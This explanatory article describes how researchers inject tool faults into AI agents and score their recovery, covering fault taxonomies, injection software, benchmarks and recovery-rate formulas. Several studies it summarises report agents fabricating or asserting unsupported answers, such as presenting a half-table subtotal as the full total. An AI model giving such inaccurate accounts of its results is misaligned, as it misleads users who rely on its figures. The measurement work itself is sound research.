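# How Recovery Is Measured When AI Agents Meet Faults and Unfamiliar Inputs

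## Faults, unfamiliar inputs and what there is to measure

An AI agent is a system in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it stops. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The actions are mostly requests to other software, such as running a database query or opening a file, so faults in that software can affect the agent. Servers time out, caches return old values, and suppliers rename fields without notice. Users also phrase requests in ways that nobody tried during development. Researchers have built tests that deliberately create these conditions and record what the agent does next. They report the results as recovery, robustness or reliability, but they don't always use those words to mean the same thing.

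### The agent loop and a sales table

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request and its own standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to outside software. If it produces a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. The scaffold, which Bolin calls the "harness", is the software around the model that runs the calls, manages the growing prompt and may retry a call on the model's behalf.

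That appended text is the model's only source of information about the outside world. If a file read returns half a file with no sign that the rest is missing, the prompt contains only that half, and every later step builds on it. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. If each call had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 100 calls would include at least one bad call about 63% of the time.

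Suppose someone asks an agent for total sales, and the figures are in a table column headed "amount". Normally the agent makes one read call, receives all the rows, adds them up and reports the correct total, $48,750. Now suppose that only the reply to the read call changes.

| Variant | What the read call returns | What would lead to the right total |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message after a long wait, and no rows | Trying again or, if the server stays down, finding another copy of the table |
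| Half the table | Half the rows in the usual format, with no warning | Checking the number of rows against a separate count, then fetching the rest |
| Renamed column | All the rows, all correct, with "amount" now headed "sale_value" | Reading the new header and adding up that column |

The half-table variant comes from an experiment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), in which an agent received half the rows of such a table and reported 32,000 as the revenue "across all rows". *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a stress-test suite for agents, includes all three kinds of fault and traces each to an ordinary cause: a spike in response time, a truncated reply, and a mismatch between versions of an API (the interface through which one program calls another).

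A remedy for one variant of a fault may not help with another. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded agents working with real tools, then replayed the runs with a fault inserted into one of the tools' replies. For the weakest of their five agents, an automatic retry raised success on timeouts from as few as 30% of cases to 100%. When the fault was an out-of-date value, the same agent succeeded about three or four times in ten, whichever mitigation they switched on. An out-of-date value, like half a table, looks normal, so it does not trigger a rule that retries after errors.

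### Fault, error and failure

In everyday English, "fault", "error" and "failure" are close to interchangeable. Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish them, and many use the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers to its users departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error. An error does not always lead to a failure, since the system may never use the incorrect state or may overwrite it in time. A fault that is not currently producing an error is called dormant.

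In the half-table variant, the fault is a bug in the database server's code for splitting long replies into pages. When the bug leaves a truncated list in the server's memory, that list is an error, and when the server sends it out as though it were complete, the server has failed. Avižienis and colleagues give the general rule that when system A serves system B, a failure of A appears to B as an external fault. Here the agent takes in the short list, and its prompt now contains an error, a subtotal of 32,000. If the agent reports that subtotal as the answer, it has failed too, and anyone who copies the figure into a budget passes the error on. If it instead compares row counts before answering and fetches the missing rows, it has recovered, after the error but before any failure of its own.

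What a recovery test measures depends on whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model together with its scaffold. If a scaffold retries a timed-out call and the second attempt succeeds, the model may see only a normal result. According to the *Errors* page in the documentation for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool error comes back as a result with an error flag, which the model can read and act on, whereas a protocol error never reaches the model. An evaluator who injects a protocol error is therefore testing the scaffold at least as much as the model.

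Avižienis and colleagues also separate failures that come with a warning signal, like the timeout, from failures that do not, like the half table. Agent researchers call the first kind explicit faults and the second silent faults. (In the older taxonomy, a "silent failure" means that a system delivers nothing at all.) The signal strongly affects how agents respond. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put single faults into 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models on them. The agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so even the 58.8% partly reflects a general tendency to report problems.

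The renamed column fits the scheme less easily. If the server's owner had promised to keep the column names, the rename breaks that promise and the server has failed. If nobody promised this, the server did what it should and there is no external fault. The fault is then inside the agent, perhaps in a line of code it wrote that adds up "amount" and counts a missing column as zero. Avižienis and colleagues cover this case too. They describe dormant internal faults that become active when the right input arrives, as the new header does here. Researchers who test agents seldom discuss this, and they generally use "fault" for the external kind, a tool that misbehaves.

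### Unfamiliar inputs

A model's *training distribution* is the statistical source of the examples it learned from, or roughly how often each kind of input appeared. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a source that differs from a stated reference, usually the training data. A single unusual input is not necessarily OOD, because it may be a rare draw from the reference source. Sources can differ in several ways, such as format or subject matter.

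A reply is faulty if the tool did not do what it should have done, and unfamiliar if the model has not encountered anything like it before. A timeout message is a fault, but the code and technical discussion used to train language models very probably contain thousands of them. In the case of the renamed column, the data are correct, but the layout may never have appeared in the training data.

A fault and an unfamiliar input can also occur together. For example, the server's owner might install a new version that drops half the rows and puts the rest in an unfamiliar layout. If the agent then reports a wrong total, an evaluator can't tell from that result alone whether the missing rows or the new layout caused it. To find out, the evaluator has to run the task in four versions: the old layout with all the rows and with half, and the new layout with all the rows and with half.

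Published tests classify similar changes differently. *ReliabilityBench* counts a changed schema (the names and arrangement of the fields) as a fault. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, count a renamed API parameter as a change of environment, which they score separately from faults. In Kraishan's version of schema drift, the tool rejects the call with an error about an unknown argument, which alerts the agent to the rename. The agent gets no such alert about the renamed column in the sales table. Two scores for "schema drift" may therefore measure very different things.

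Rabanser and colleagues also have some evidence that models that tolerate one kind of disturbance may not tolerate another. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks (fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule). They injected tool faults with a probability of 0.2, altered the format of the tool interfaces, and separately rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models scored near the maximum under the faults and format changes, but they differed widely under rephrasing, and some lost a good deal of accuracy. The rephrasing result is limited evidence about OOD inputs, because a request that departs from the benchmark's wording may still be well within what the model saw in training. They also caution that their perturbations cover only some of the changes that agents face in practice.

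None of the faults in these examples is malicious. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault an attack, and attacks are a separate subject. Rabanser and colleagues also leave attacks out of their measurements, which cover natural variation and incidental faults. The literature does not always separate the two (Mazumder and Lia mention a poisoned tool description alongside timeouts and stale values). Separating them makes sense because one can at least try to estimate how often incidental faults occur, whereas an attacker looks for whichever fault the agent handles worst, so an agent's average performance on incidental faults is a poor guide to its performance under attack.

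### What a clean score leaves out

Most benchmarks give the agent tools that work. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) makes this complaint about current benchmarks, which assume that tools respond correctly and on time. Some arithmetic shows what the assumption costs. Let *C* be the agent's success rate when nothing goes wrong, *F* its success rate when a fault reaches it, and *q* the share of tasks in real use that meet a fault. Its success rate in use is then

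(1 − *q*) × *C* + *q* × *F*.

A clean benchmark estimates *C* and gives no direct information about the other two quantities. Two agents could both succeed on 90% of clean tasks, while one succeeds on 85% of faulted tasks and the other on 20%. If one task in ten meets a fault, they succeed on 89.5% and 83% of all tasks in use. If three in ten do, the figures are 88.5% and 69%. The same calculation applies to unfamiliar inputs, with *q* as the share of tasks that contain one.

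The evidence is mixed on whether *C* predicts *F* well enough to make measuring *F* unnecessary, partly because "coping better" can mean either succeeding more often under faults or keeping a larger share of the fault-free score. Kaynar and colleagues found that the larger of two Llama models gave correct answers on 33.0% of the runs in their fault conditions, against 18.9% for the smaller, though some of that gain may be competence that the larger model would also have shown on a clean run. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compares two sizes of gpt-oss by the share of its fault-free score that each kept once faults began, and the larger model did not keep a larger share. That comparison covers only two models from one family on 25 tasks, so it can't settle the question, but the result is enough to make *F* worth measuring directly.

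Even *C* is less reliable than a single percentage suggests. When Kraishan ran the same model twice on the same task without faults, the two runs left the environment in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. An evaluator who compares one faulted run with one clean run can easily mistake this ordinary variation for damage from the fault. Rabanser and colleagues add that a mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails just as often but at random, although a user could plan around the predictable failures.

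Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. "The agent totals sales tables correctly 95% of the time" has none of these, so it is not yet a usable claim.

**What counts as recovery?** Suppose the server stays down and the agent replies that it could not read the sales table. It has not produced the total, but it has not misled anyone either, and test designers have to choose whether to score this the same as a made-up figure. That choice can change how two agents compare. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly on 67.6% of faulted runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 62.9%. The gap was wider for wrong or unsupported answers, which Haiku asserted on 19.0% of the runs and DeepSeek on 5.5%.

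**How does robustness differ from adaptation?** Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, but agent researchers use the term more broadly for performance under any departure from normal conditions. Suppose the sales column is permanently renamed. One agent reads the header every time and never gives a wrong total. Another reports zero for a week, until a correction is added to its stored notes, and gives correct totals from then on. A test at the end of the month would give both agents the same score, although only the second adapted, meaning that it changed its behaviour in response to experience, and its reports were wrong for a week before it did.

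A test score might predict which of two agents will do better without predicting how often either will report a wrong total, which someone needs to know when deciding whether to check every report by hand. A laboratory can cut half the rows from every reply, but in a working company that may happen once in ten thousand reads, alongside faults nobody thought to inject. Tools also change often, and Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about a system stays valid only while its operating conditions remain materially the same.

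## Which faults are injected, and how closely they resemble real ones

An evaluator who wants to see how an agent handles a truncated table could wait months for a reliable database to produce one. Evaluators therefore introduce faults themselves, which is called *fault injection*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of systems in which agents exchange messages, notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use. Netflix regularly broke parts of its own live service to check that the rest kept working, a practice now called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* applies the same idea to agents.

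### Four choices in a fault model

A *fault model* specifies the faults that a test introduces. For agents, it defines where each fault enters, whether it is explicit or silent, when it starts and how long it lasts.

Most injectors change what passes between the agent and its tools, but AgentChaos changes the replies of the language model itself. According to AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, the software intercepts the web traffic between the agent and the company that runs the model. It can replace a reply with a server error or cut it off at 30% of its length. A cut-off reply leaves the agent's own plan or tool call incomplete, which is a different problem from a tool returning half a table. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects faults into tool exchanges, model replies, messages between agents, and guardrails (checks meant to block forbidden behaviour).

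AgentChaos claims that its ranking of agent designs was the same with all four models tested, and concludes that an agent's architecture, rather than the model's capability, determines its robustness. Its figures for one coding benchmark contradict the first claim. MapCoder, which passes work through a fixed pipeline, lost the most with every model, between 46 and 49 percentage points, but the order of the other three designs varied between models.

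Experimenters who inject a silent fault must also decide how wrong the result should be. Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, wrapped each tool of a simple agent in a layer that could make it unreachable, slow, unresponsive or wrong. Wrong replies were either obviously garbled or slightly different from the true value. Three OpenAI models each attempted five short tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, three times under each fault. They answered correctly in 37 of 45 runs with garbled replies and in 20 of 45 with slightly altered ones, so testing only garbled replies would have understated how often wrong replies cause failures.

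Whether a fault persists determines what the agent should do. A *transient* fault clears if the agent tries again, a *permanent* one recurs on every call, and an *intermittent* one comes and goes. AgentChaos can make one call fail, every call fail, or each call fail with a probability of 30%. It can also make only the first three calls fail, which imitates a server that has received too many requests.

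The same error sometimes lasts longer in one test than in another. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) returns an error only on the model's first tool call. One of its errors is a denial of access, and a model that repeats the correct call gets full credit. Kaynar and colleagues deny access on every retry, so their agents have to find the data elsewhere or report that it is unavailable. An agent tuned to do well on one of these tests could do badly on the other.

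### What happens to a tool call

MCP-Injector, the software behind *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, sits between an agent and a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To the agent it looks like the server, and to the server it looks like the agent, so neither needs any changes. When the agent asks for the sales table, the injector does four things:

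1. It reads the tool's name and arguments.
2. It selects a fault, or none, from a weighted list, unless an earlier fault is still in progress. The selection is random but starts from a recorded number, the seed, so the same sequence of calls always meets the same faults.
3. It applies the fault. To imitate a refusal, it returns an error without contacting the server. To corrupt the data, it forwards the request, receives the correct rows and changes some of the values before passing them on.
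4. It logs what it did, so the evaluator can later check which runs a fault reached.

MCP-Injector can inject six faults: altered single characters, replaced words, data of the wrong type, an error message, a 30-second delay, and no reply at all. It cannot drop rows or rename a field, so it can produce only the timeout among the three sales-table variants. A seventh setting passes everything through unchanged, so the researchers could check whether the injector itself disturbs the agent. They found no significant difference in scores after correcting for the number of comparisons, though they could not rule out a slight effect for one pairing of model and scaffold.

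An injector can trigger faults at random or at a fixed call. Under random injection, agents that make more calls meet more faults. At the 30% setting in AgentChaos, an agent that makes two calls has a 49% chance of meeting no fault, and one that makes ten calls has a 3% chance. Needing few calls is an advantage in use, but the score does not show whether the agent handles faults well or merely avoids them. In an extreme case reported by Iannillo, a tool was set to hang, and in every run with a correct answer, the agent had never called that tool.

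The mix of faults that reaches an agent can also differ considerably from the mix the evaluator specified. MCP-Injector's list gave intermittent faults 8.0% of the weight, but only 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired were intermittent. Permanent word replacement had a weight of 12.5% but produced 28.9% of the fired faults. The corrupted replies looked like successes, so agents kept calling the tools, and each further call logged another fault.

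Zhou and colleagues avoid this by always injecting at the first tool call, so every model meets the fault at the same step. Mazumder and Lia's method replays a recorded run, and the developer picks the tool and the call number at which the fault occurs. Calls not in the recording go to the real tools. The developer can then repair the agent and run it against the same fault. However, a fixed test covers only one position. Recovery from a timeout on the first call is weak evidence that an agent would recover from one on the fiftieth, when its prompt is long and it may already have changed files.

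A fault with a fixed target may still not reach the agent. In 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the targeted call. In 84 of the 307 runs where their truncation fault fired, it changed nothing, for instance because the reply had only one row. Under *SSCBench* (2026), evaluators can claim that an agent relied on a wrong value despite contrary evidence only if that evidence appeared before the agent first used the value. A tool that counts the rows of the sales table could reveal that half of them are missing, but an agent that never calls the tool has not seen that evidence.

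### A mix of faults from public bug reports

To decide how often each fault should appear, the MCP-Injector team collected 1,774 active GitHub repositories of MCP tool servers in September 2025. From each, they took up to 200 recent issues (often problem reports) and pull requests (proposed code changes). Removing duplicates, build problems, and non-English discussions left 57,240 threads. They then used GPT-4o to label each thread with a type of failure and its persistence. About three quarters of the threads, 42,411, described no failure.

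Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labels match no more often than chance and 1 when they always match, was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence. The team's wording suggests that these figures measure agreement between the two researchers. If so, they show that people can apply the categories consistently, but not how accurately GPT-4o applied them to the other 57,000 threads.

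The team built its fault mix from the 13,824 threads with a usable label for both type and persistence. Of these, 91.3% described a permanent fault, 8.0% an intermittent one and 0.75% a transient one. Explicit errors made up 71.2%, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and delays and missing replies 9.7%.

The share of permanent faults is probably too high, because few people report a problem that disappears when they try again. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 failures occur, 80 transient and 20 permanent, and that users report 1% of the transient ones and half of the permanent ones. On average, they would file 0.8 reports of transient faults and 10 of permanent ones, so about 93% of the reports would describe permanent faults, although only 20% of the failures were permanent. The researchers acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile. They also compare it with a study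 of 520 software faults from space missions, in which 61.4% were bugs that recur reliably, also a majority but well short of 91.3%. Iannillo, the first author of the MCP-Injector paper, had written a year earlier that most incidents in production are transient, though he gave no figures.

Even an unbiased collection of threads would give only the relative frequencies of faults, such as whether explicit errors are more common than wrong values. It couldn't show how many calls in a thousand go wrong, because people don't open threads about calls that worked. It therefore gives no estimate of *q*, the share of tasks in use that meet a fault. One thread about a permanent bug may also represent thousands of failed calls, so the mix of faults per call could differ from the mix per thread in either direction.

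The experiment consisted of 1,350 runs. Two models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted 25 tasks in three scaffolds under three conditions: without the injector, with the injector passing everything through, and with faults. The team ran each combination three times, and another language model graded the results out of 10. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 with the passive injector to 3.23 with faults, a drop of 60%. No fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition, and without those runs the drop is 67%.

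This drop is a poor measure of how badly agents recover, because once MCP-Injector draws a permanent fault, it applies that fault to every later call to every tool. In about two thirds of draws the fault is a permanent error message, so the agent gets no data from any tool, however often it retries or switches. It can then only answer from memory or admit that it can't do the task. One agent said it could not use the map search and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. Another answered a question about upcoming AI conferences from memory and scored 9.4. The labels from GitHub record the type and persistence of a fault but not how many of a server's tools it affected, so the decision to apply faults to all of them did not come from the data.

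The same problem limits the comparison between the two models, because a model that is better at recovering has little opportunity to show it when no tool returns usable data. The paper's subtitle claims that "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference in that share runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a substantial advantage. The larger model completed 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap was present without faults. The larger model also received more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9).

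### Faults that always leave a way through

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, instead designed their benchmark, ToolBench-X, so that every fault leaves at least one path to the correct answer. They prompted language models to write the tasks and a set of small Python tools for each, then to modify the working tools so that they misbehaved. An automatic check ran the unmodified tools and the expected workaround to confirm that both led to the same answer. Five people also reviewed the tasks. Of 1,250 candidates, 1,106 remained.

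Each task contains one of five types of fault, which the researchers call hazards. The examples below apply them to the sales table, and the last column gives the average accuracy of the twelve models tested.

| Hazard | Example | A way to the right answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The total comes back as "USD 48,750.00" inside another field | Extract the number and put it in the required form | 58% |
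| Specification drift | The documentation says "amount" but the tool returns "sale_value" | Match the new name to the old one | 42% |
| Execution failure | The read call times out | Retry a limited number of times, or use another tool | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Two tables needed for the total disagree, or one is incomplete | Check that each is complete and reconcile them | 32% |
| Invocation error | The agent asks for March, but an adapter drops the month from the request | Check what the tool received and rebuild the call | 26% |

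The researchers assigned each hazard only to tasks it suited, so different hazards were tested on different sets of tasks. Some of the gap between 58% and 26% may therefore reflect how hard the tasks were even without the hazards.

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest overall accuracy, at 0.513. GPT-5.4 scored 0.453, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.410, and Kimi-K2.6 scored lowest, at 0.212. Several of these models now have successors, which may do better.

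Interpreting the 0.513 requires knowing how often the same model solves the same tasks when the tools work. Tian and colleagues report this clean accuracy only for five models on a sample of 200 tasks. It was roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher than accuracy with faults, so the faults clearly caused most of the failures in that sample. They report no clean accuracy for all twelve models on the full benchmark. The automatic check cannot replace it, because the check shows only that the tools can produce the right answer, not that a given model would have used them correctly. Zhou and colleagues report clean and disturbed accuracy for all 21 of their models on a common set of 199 requests, and found that runtime errors lowered accuracy by about 30%.

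On the same 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues asked why the models failed. They gave models another attempt at failed tasks, with either a short hint about what was wrong with the tools or ten more rounds of interaction and no hint. Hints raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while extra rounds raised it by 3.5 to 11.5. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 0.840 with a hint and 0.520 with only the extra rounds. The researchers conclude that agents mostly fail to diagnose the problem and can often solve it once they know what it is.

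The published prompts make that conclusion less secure. The instructions allow "at most one unguided retry per failed tool" when there is no hint, so a model that followed them could not get past a fault that needed two retries. The prompt for filling in a tool's arguments also lists fields that the hint requires, which suggests that some hints did more than name the hazard. Hints may therefore have helped partly by lifting the retry limit or by supplying part of the solution. A fairer comparison would allow the same number of retries with and without hints, and limit each hint to naming the hazard.

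ToolBench-X keeps every task solvable, so a low score can't be blamed on impossible tasks. This excludes the common situation in which a real fault has no workaround and the agent should stop and say so. ToolBench-X gives no credit for stopping, so it rewards agents that always keep trying. MCP-Injector creates many runs in which nothing the agent tries with its tools can work, but its grading also gives little or no credit for reporting this.

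### Published fault types and scripted errors

MCP server maintainers encounter many more kinds of fault than any of these injectors can inject. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorts 833 bug threads from 473 repositories into 73 types, and the 55 developers surveyed added no new class. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) places 88% of faults in three categories that concern the server's settings and its configuration with tools and host applications.

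These counts do not directly measure gaps in the injectors, because both taxonomies include causes, while an injector reproduces what the agent sees. A missing software package, a wrong setting and an expired key might all reach the agent as an error message, so one scripted error can represent all three in a test of how an agent reacts to a single failed call. Faults that unfold over several messages need more than one scripted error, such as the problems with cancelling requests in the taxonomy of runtime faults. A late reply to a cancelled request could confuse an agent in a way that no single altered reply would.

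Publishing a list of fault types also lets developers prepare for them. A developer might make an agent compare row counts after every read. The agent still wouldn't know in advance which read will be truncated, and the same check would catch truncation in real use, so this would improve the agent. If it instead learns to recognise the exact wording of an injected error, only its score improves. In ToolBench-X, developers can also predict where faults will fire, because the task, the tool, the call and a fixed seed determine this, and Tian and colleagues have published the code. New seeds would make the timing uncertain again. To test how an agent copes with a type of fault that nobody prepared it for, evaluators would have to keep some types secret.

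Some tests hint to the agent that a fault is present. The ToolBench-X prompt lists "retry" and "fallback" among the model's four possible actions and includes an instruction to treat missing fields and explicit errors as unresolved evidence. Few users would include such a warning in an ordinary request. MCP-Injector attaches a header to the replies it alters so that logging software can identify them, but a scaffold that copied the header into the prompt would reveal to the model which replies were altered. Tests in which every run contains a fault also don't penalize an agent for always being suspicious. Including clean runs would show how often it raises false alarms.

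There is some evidence that training an agent on certain faults helps it handle others. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on misspelt requests, misleading tool descriptions and similar disturbances, but not on runtime errors, and then tested it on runtime errors. After ordinary training, the same model was less accurate with these errors than without them. The training on other faults closed about 27% of that gap.

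Simulated errors also tend to be clearer than real ones. In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, a timeout returns the words "Tool execution timed out", and a changed parameter produces a message that names the parameter. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), which describes a way to train agents to recover, uses a language model to write the errors. It gives this model the reference solution and asks for an "actionable" message that helps the agent understand why its call failed. Real servers produce errors without access to such a solution. Kaynar and colleagues instead obtain some of their errors from a real operating system and a local web server, arguing that real errors differ from scripted ones. Running the same fault with the original message and with a short substitute would show how much the difference in messages changes what agents do.

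A test may not reproduce a fault faithfully, even when that type of fault is known to occur. Zhou and colleagues link each of their 22 disturbances to a GitHub issue or a published study. In one of the cases they cite, the software had no time limit by default and could wait forever for a slow tool. The benchmark's timeout always gives the agent a message, but an agent stuck waiting in this way would receive none.

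How closely an injected silent fault resembles a real one depends on whether its wrong values look plausible. To imitate an incorrect result, MCP-Injector gives each word a 35% chance of being replaced with a random value of the same type. The researchers chose that percentage because the GitHub threads rarely record how wrong a result was. A reply with a third of its words replaced looks more like the garbled values in Iannillo's experiment than the slightly altered ones, and his agents coped much better with the garbled values. Even a test that takes its mix of faults from real reports can therefore make silent faults easier to notice than they are in use.

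## Recovery as a rate: the formulas and what each one hides

An injector's logs record which runs a fault reached and how each run ended. To compare agents, an evaluator has to reduce those logs to a few numbers. Published tests do this in different ways, and an agent can score better than another on one measure and worse on a different one.

### Three numbers from the same runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with working tools and solves 80. An evaluator then repeats the 100 tasks with a fault injector switched on. A fault reaches the agent in 60 runs (the *exposed runs*), and 24 of those still succeed. In the other 40 runs, no fault fires before the agent finishes, and 32 succeed.

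*Success under faults* is the share of all runs that succeed while the injector is on. Here it is (24 + 32) ÷ 100, or 56%, which measures how much work gets done under these exact injector settings. Dividing it by the clean success rate gives the *ratio of faulted to clean accuracy*, 56 ÷ 80 = 0.70, the share of its normal performance that the agent keeps. The *recovery rate* leaves out the unexposed runs and measures how often a run still succeeds once a fault has reached it, here 24 ÷ 60 = 40%. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate alongside a measure of the resources recovery uses.

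In the earlier formula for success in use, the clean success rate was *C* and the recovery rate was *F*. If *e* is the share of runs exposed, and unexposed runs succeed as often as clean ones, as they do here, then

ratio = 1 − *e* × (1 − *F* ÷ *C*).

In the example, *F* ÷ *C* is 0.5. This describes the agent's handling of faults better than the 40% does, because the agent would have failed about 12 of the 60 exposed tasks even with working tools. It would have solved about 48, and the faults made it fail half of those.

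The formula for success in use then gives the success rate at other fault frequencies. If one task in twenty meets a comparable fault, the rate is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%. A reader can't calculate this from the 56% or the 0.70 alone, because both figures depend on how many runs the injector happened to reach.

All three measures treat the 36 failed exposed runs the same way, whether the agent admitted that it had no answer or made one up. They also count some successes that involved no recovery, since an agent may answer from memory, or the fault may hit a call whose result the agent never needed.

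The ratio can also rank a weak agent above a strong one. An agent that solves 10 tasks without faults and 10 with them scores 1, while one that solves 90 without faults and 81 with them scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 so that an agent can't get extra credit for doing better with faults than without. The cap biases scores slightly downward. Suppose faults have no effect on an agent, and chance alone moves its measured ratio up or down by about 0.05 (one standard deviation). The cap lowers results above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, so the average score is about 0.98.

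### When one agent meets more faults than another

A second agent also solves 80 tasks in clean runs, but it makes fewer tool calls, so faults reach only 20 of its runs. It recovers in 6 of those and succeeds in 64 of the 80 unexposed runs.

| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed runs | 60 | 20 |
| Success under faults | 56% | 70% |
| Ratio to clean accuracy | 0.70 | 0.875 |
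| Recovery rate | 40% | 30% |

The second agent leads on success and the ratio because it avoided faults, although it handles them worse. Which agent a user should prefer depends on how faults arise. If every call carries its own small risk, avoiding faults ought to count in an agent's favor. But if the database is down all afternoon, both agents will meet the fault whatever they do. With 40 exposed runs each, the first agent would succeed on 64 tasks and the second on 60.

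Using the recovery rate does not solve the problem, because exposed runs are not a random sample of tasks. Suppose half the tasks take 2 calls, half take 20, and each call has a 5% chance of a fault. About 10% of the short runs and 64% of the long ones then have at least one fault, so 87% of exposed runs are long. Suppose also that the agent solves every short task and 60% of the long ones, and that faults never change the outcome. Its clean score is 80% and its recovery rate is 65%. An evaluator could easily attribute the 15-point gap to the faults, but it comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

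Statisticians face the same choice in drug trials when some patients skip the drug. Comparing all patients by the group they were assigned to keeps the groups alike but understates the drug's effect. Comparing only those who took it avoids this, but those patients may differ from the rest in other ways.

A better injector can make exposure to faults more equal. Zhu and colleagues attach the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so it affects whichever one the agent calls first. *Bench2Robust* (2026), an injection framework that works with several existing benchmarks, limits exposure instead. Each call has a 40% chance of a random fault, but the framework injects at most five such faults and never more than two in a row on the same tool. An agent that keeps trying a tool will therefore get past the random faults by its third attempt. If the faults were independent, three in a row would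 occur 6.4% of the time.

*Bench2Robust* also separates tasks in which the original route stays open from tasks in which a permanently blocked tool forces the agent to switch, and it does not count the blocking against the fault budget. A single recovery rate for both kinds of task would make an agent that only ever retries look moderately good at recovery in general, even though it fails when it has to switch.

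Evaluators who can't change the injector can still compare each exposed run with clean runs of the same task. They need several clean runs per task because an agent's outcomes often vary across runs. At a minimum, they can publish the number of exposed runs beside each score.

### Several faults in one run

The recovery rate counts each exposed run once, whether it had one fault or five. Designers of fault-tolerant computers count each fault instead. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider introduced *coverage* in 1969, while modelling computers that repair themselves by switching in spare parts. Coverage, usually written *c*, is the probability that a system recovers given that a fault has occurred.

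A simple model turns coverage into a success rate. An agent takes *n* steps, each step has probability *p* of a fault, and nothing else can cause failure. A step ruins the run only if a fault occurs and the agent does not recover from it, which has probability *p*(1 − *c*). The agent therefore gets through all *n* steps with probability

(1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If a run has 40 steps and each step has a 5% chance of a fault, the agent meets two faults on average. It succeeds in about 36% of runs if its coverage (the share of faults it handles) is 0.5, 82% if it is 0.9 and 98% if it is 0.99. To succeed in 95% of runs, it would need coverage of about 0.974, or about 0.997 if each run had 400 steps.

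In the model, a recovery rate counted by the run also depends on task length. With coverage at 0.9 and a fault rate of 5%, 88% of exposed runs succeed on 10-step tasks, compared with 79% on 40-step tasks, because more of the longer exposed runs contain a second or third fault. Two benchmarks could therefore report different recovery rates for the same agent even though it handles each fault equally well on both.

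The formula assumes that faults occur independently and that the agent has the same chance of recovering from each one. Neither assumption holds for real tools and agents. A server that is down for one call is probably down for the next. Suppose one run in twenty hits a server that stays down for all 40 steps, and the other nineteen meet no faults. The fault rate per call is still 5%, but at least 95% of runs succeed, even if the agent never recovers from a fault.

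Coverage can also differ between tasks. If an agent recovers from every fault on half its tasks and from none on the other half, its average coverage is 0.5, but it succeeds in 56% of 40-step runs instead of the 36% the formula predicts. Within a run, an unnoticed wrong value stays in the agent's prompt and can cause errors in later steps. An agent that has learned that a server is unreliable may handle the next fault better than the first. Recovery also takes extra calls, each of which can run into another fault. The formula therefore shows how much coverage a long task needs, but it predicts actual benchmark scores poorly.

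### Extra calls and fixed budgets

*Recovery cost* is the number of extra tool calls a recovered run makes compared with a fault-free run of the same task. If the 24 recovered runs in the first example used 168 calls, and the same tasks took 120 calls with working tools, each recovery took an average of 2 extra calls.

This average covers only runs that recovered, which favours agents that give up early. Suppose ten tasks each hit a fault, and five can be fixed with one extra call while the other five need six. An agent that stops after one extra call recovers five tasks, with an average of 1 extra call. An agent that persists recovers all ten, with an average of 3.5. The persistent agent scores worse on this measure, even though it matches the other on the easy faults and also fixes the hard ones.

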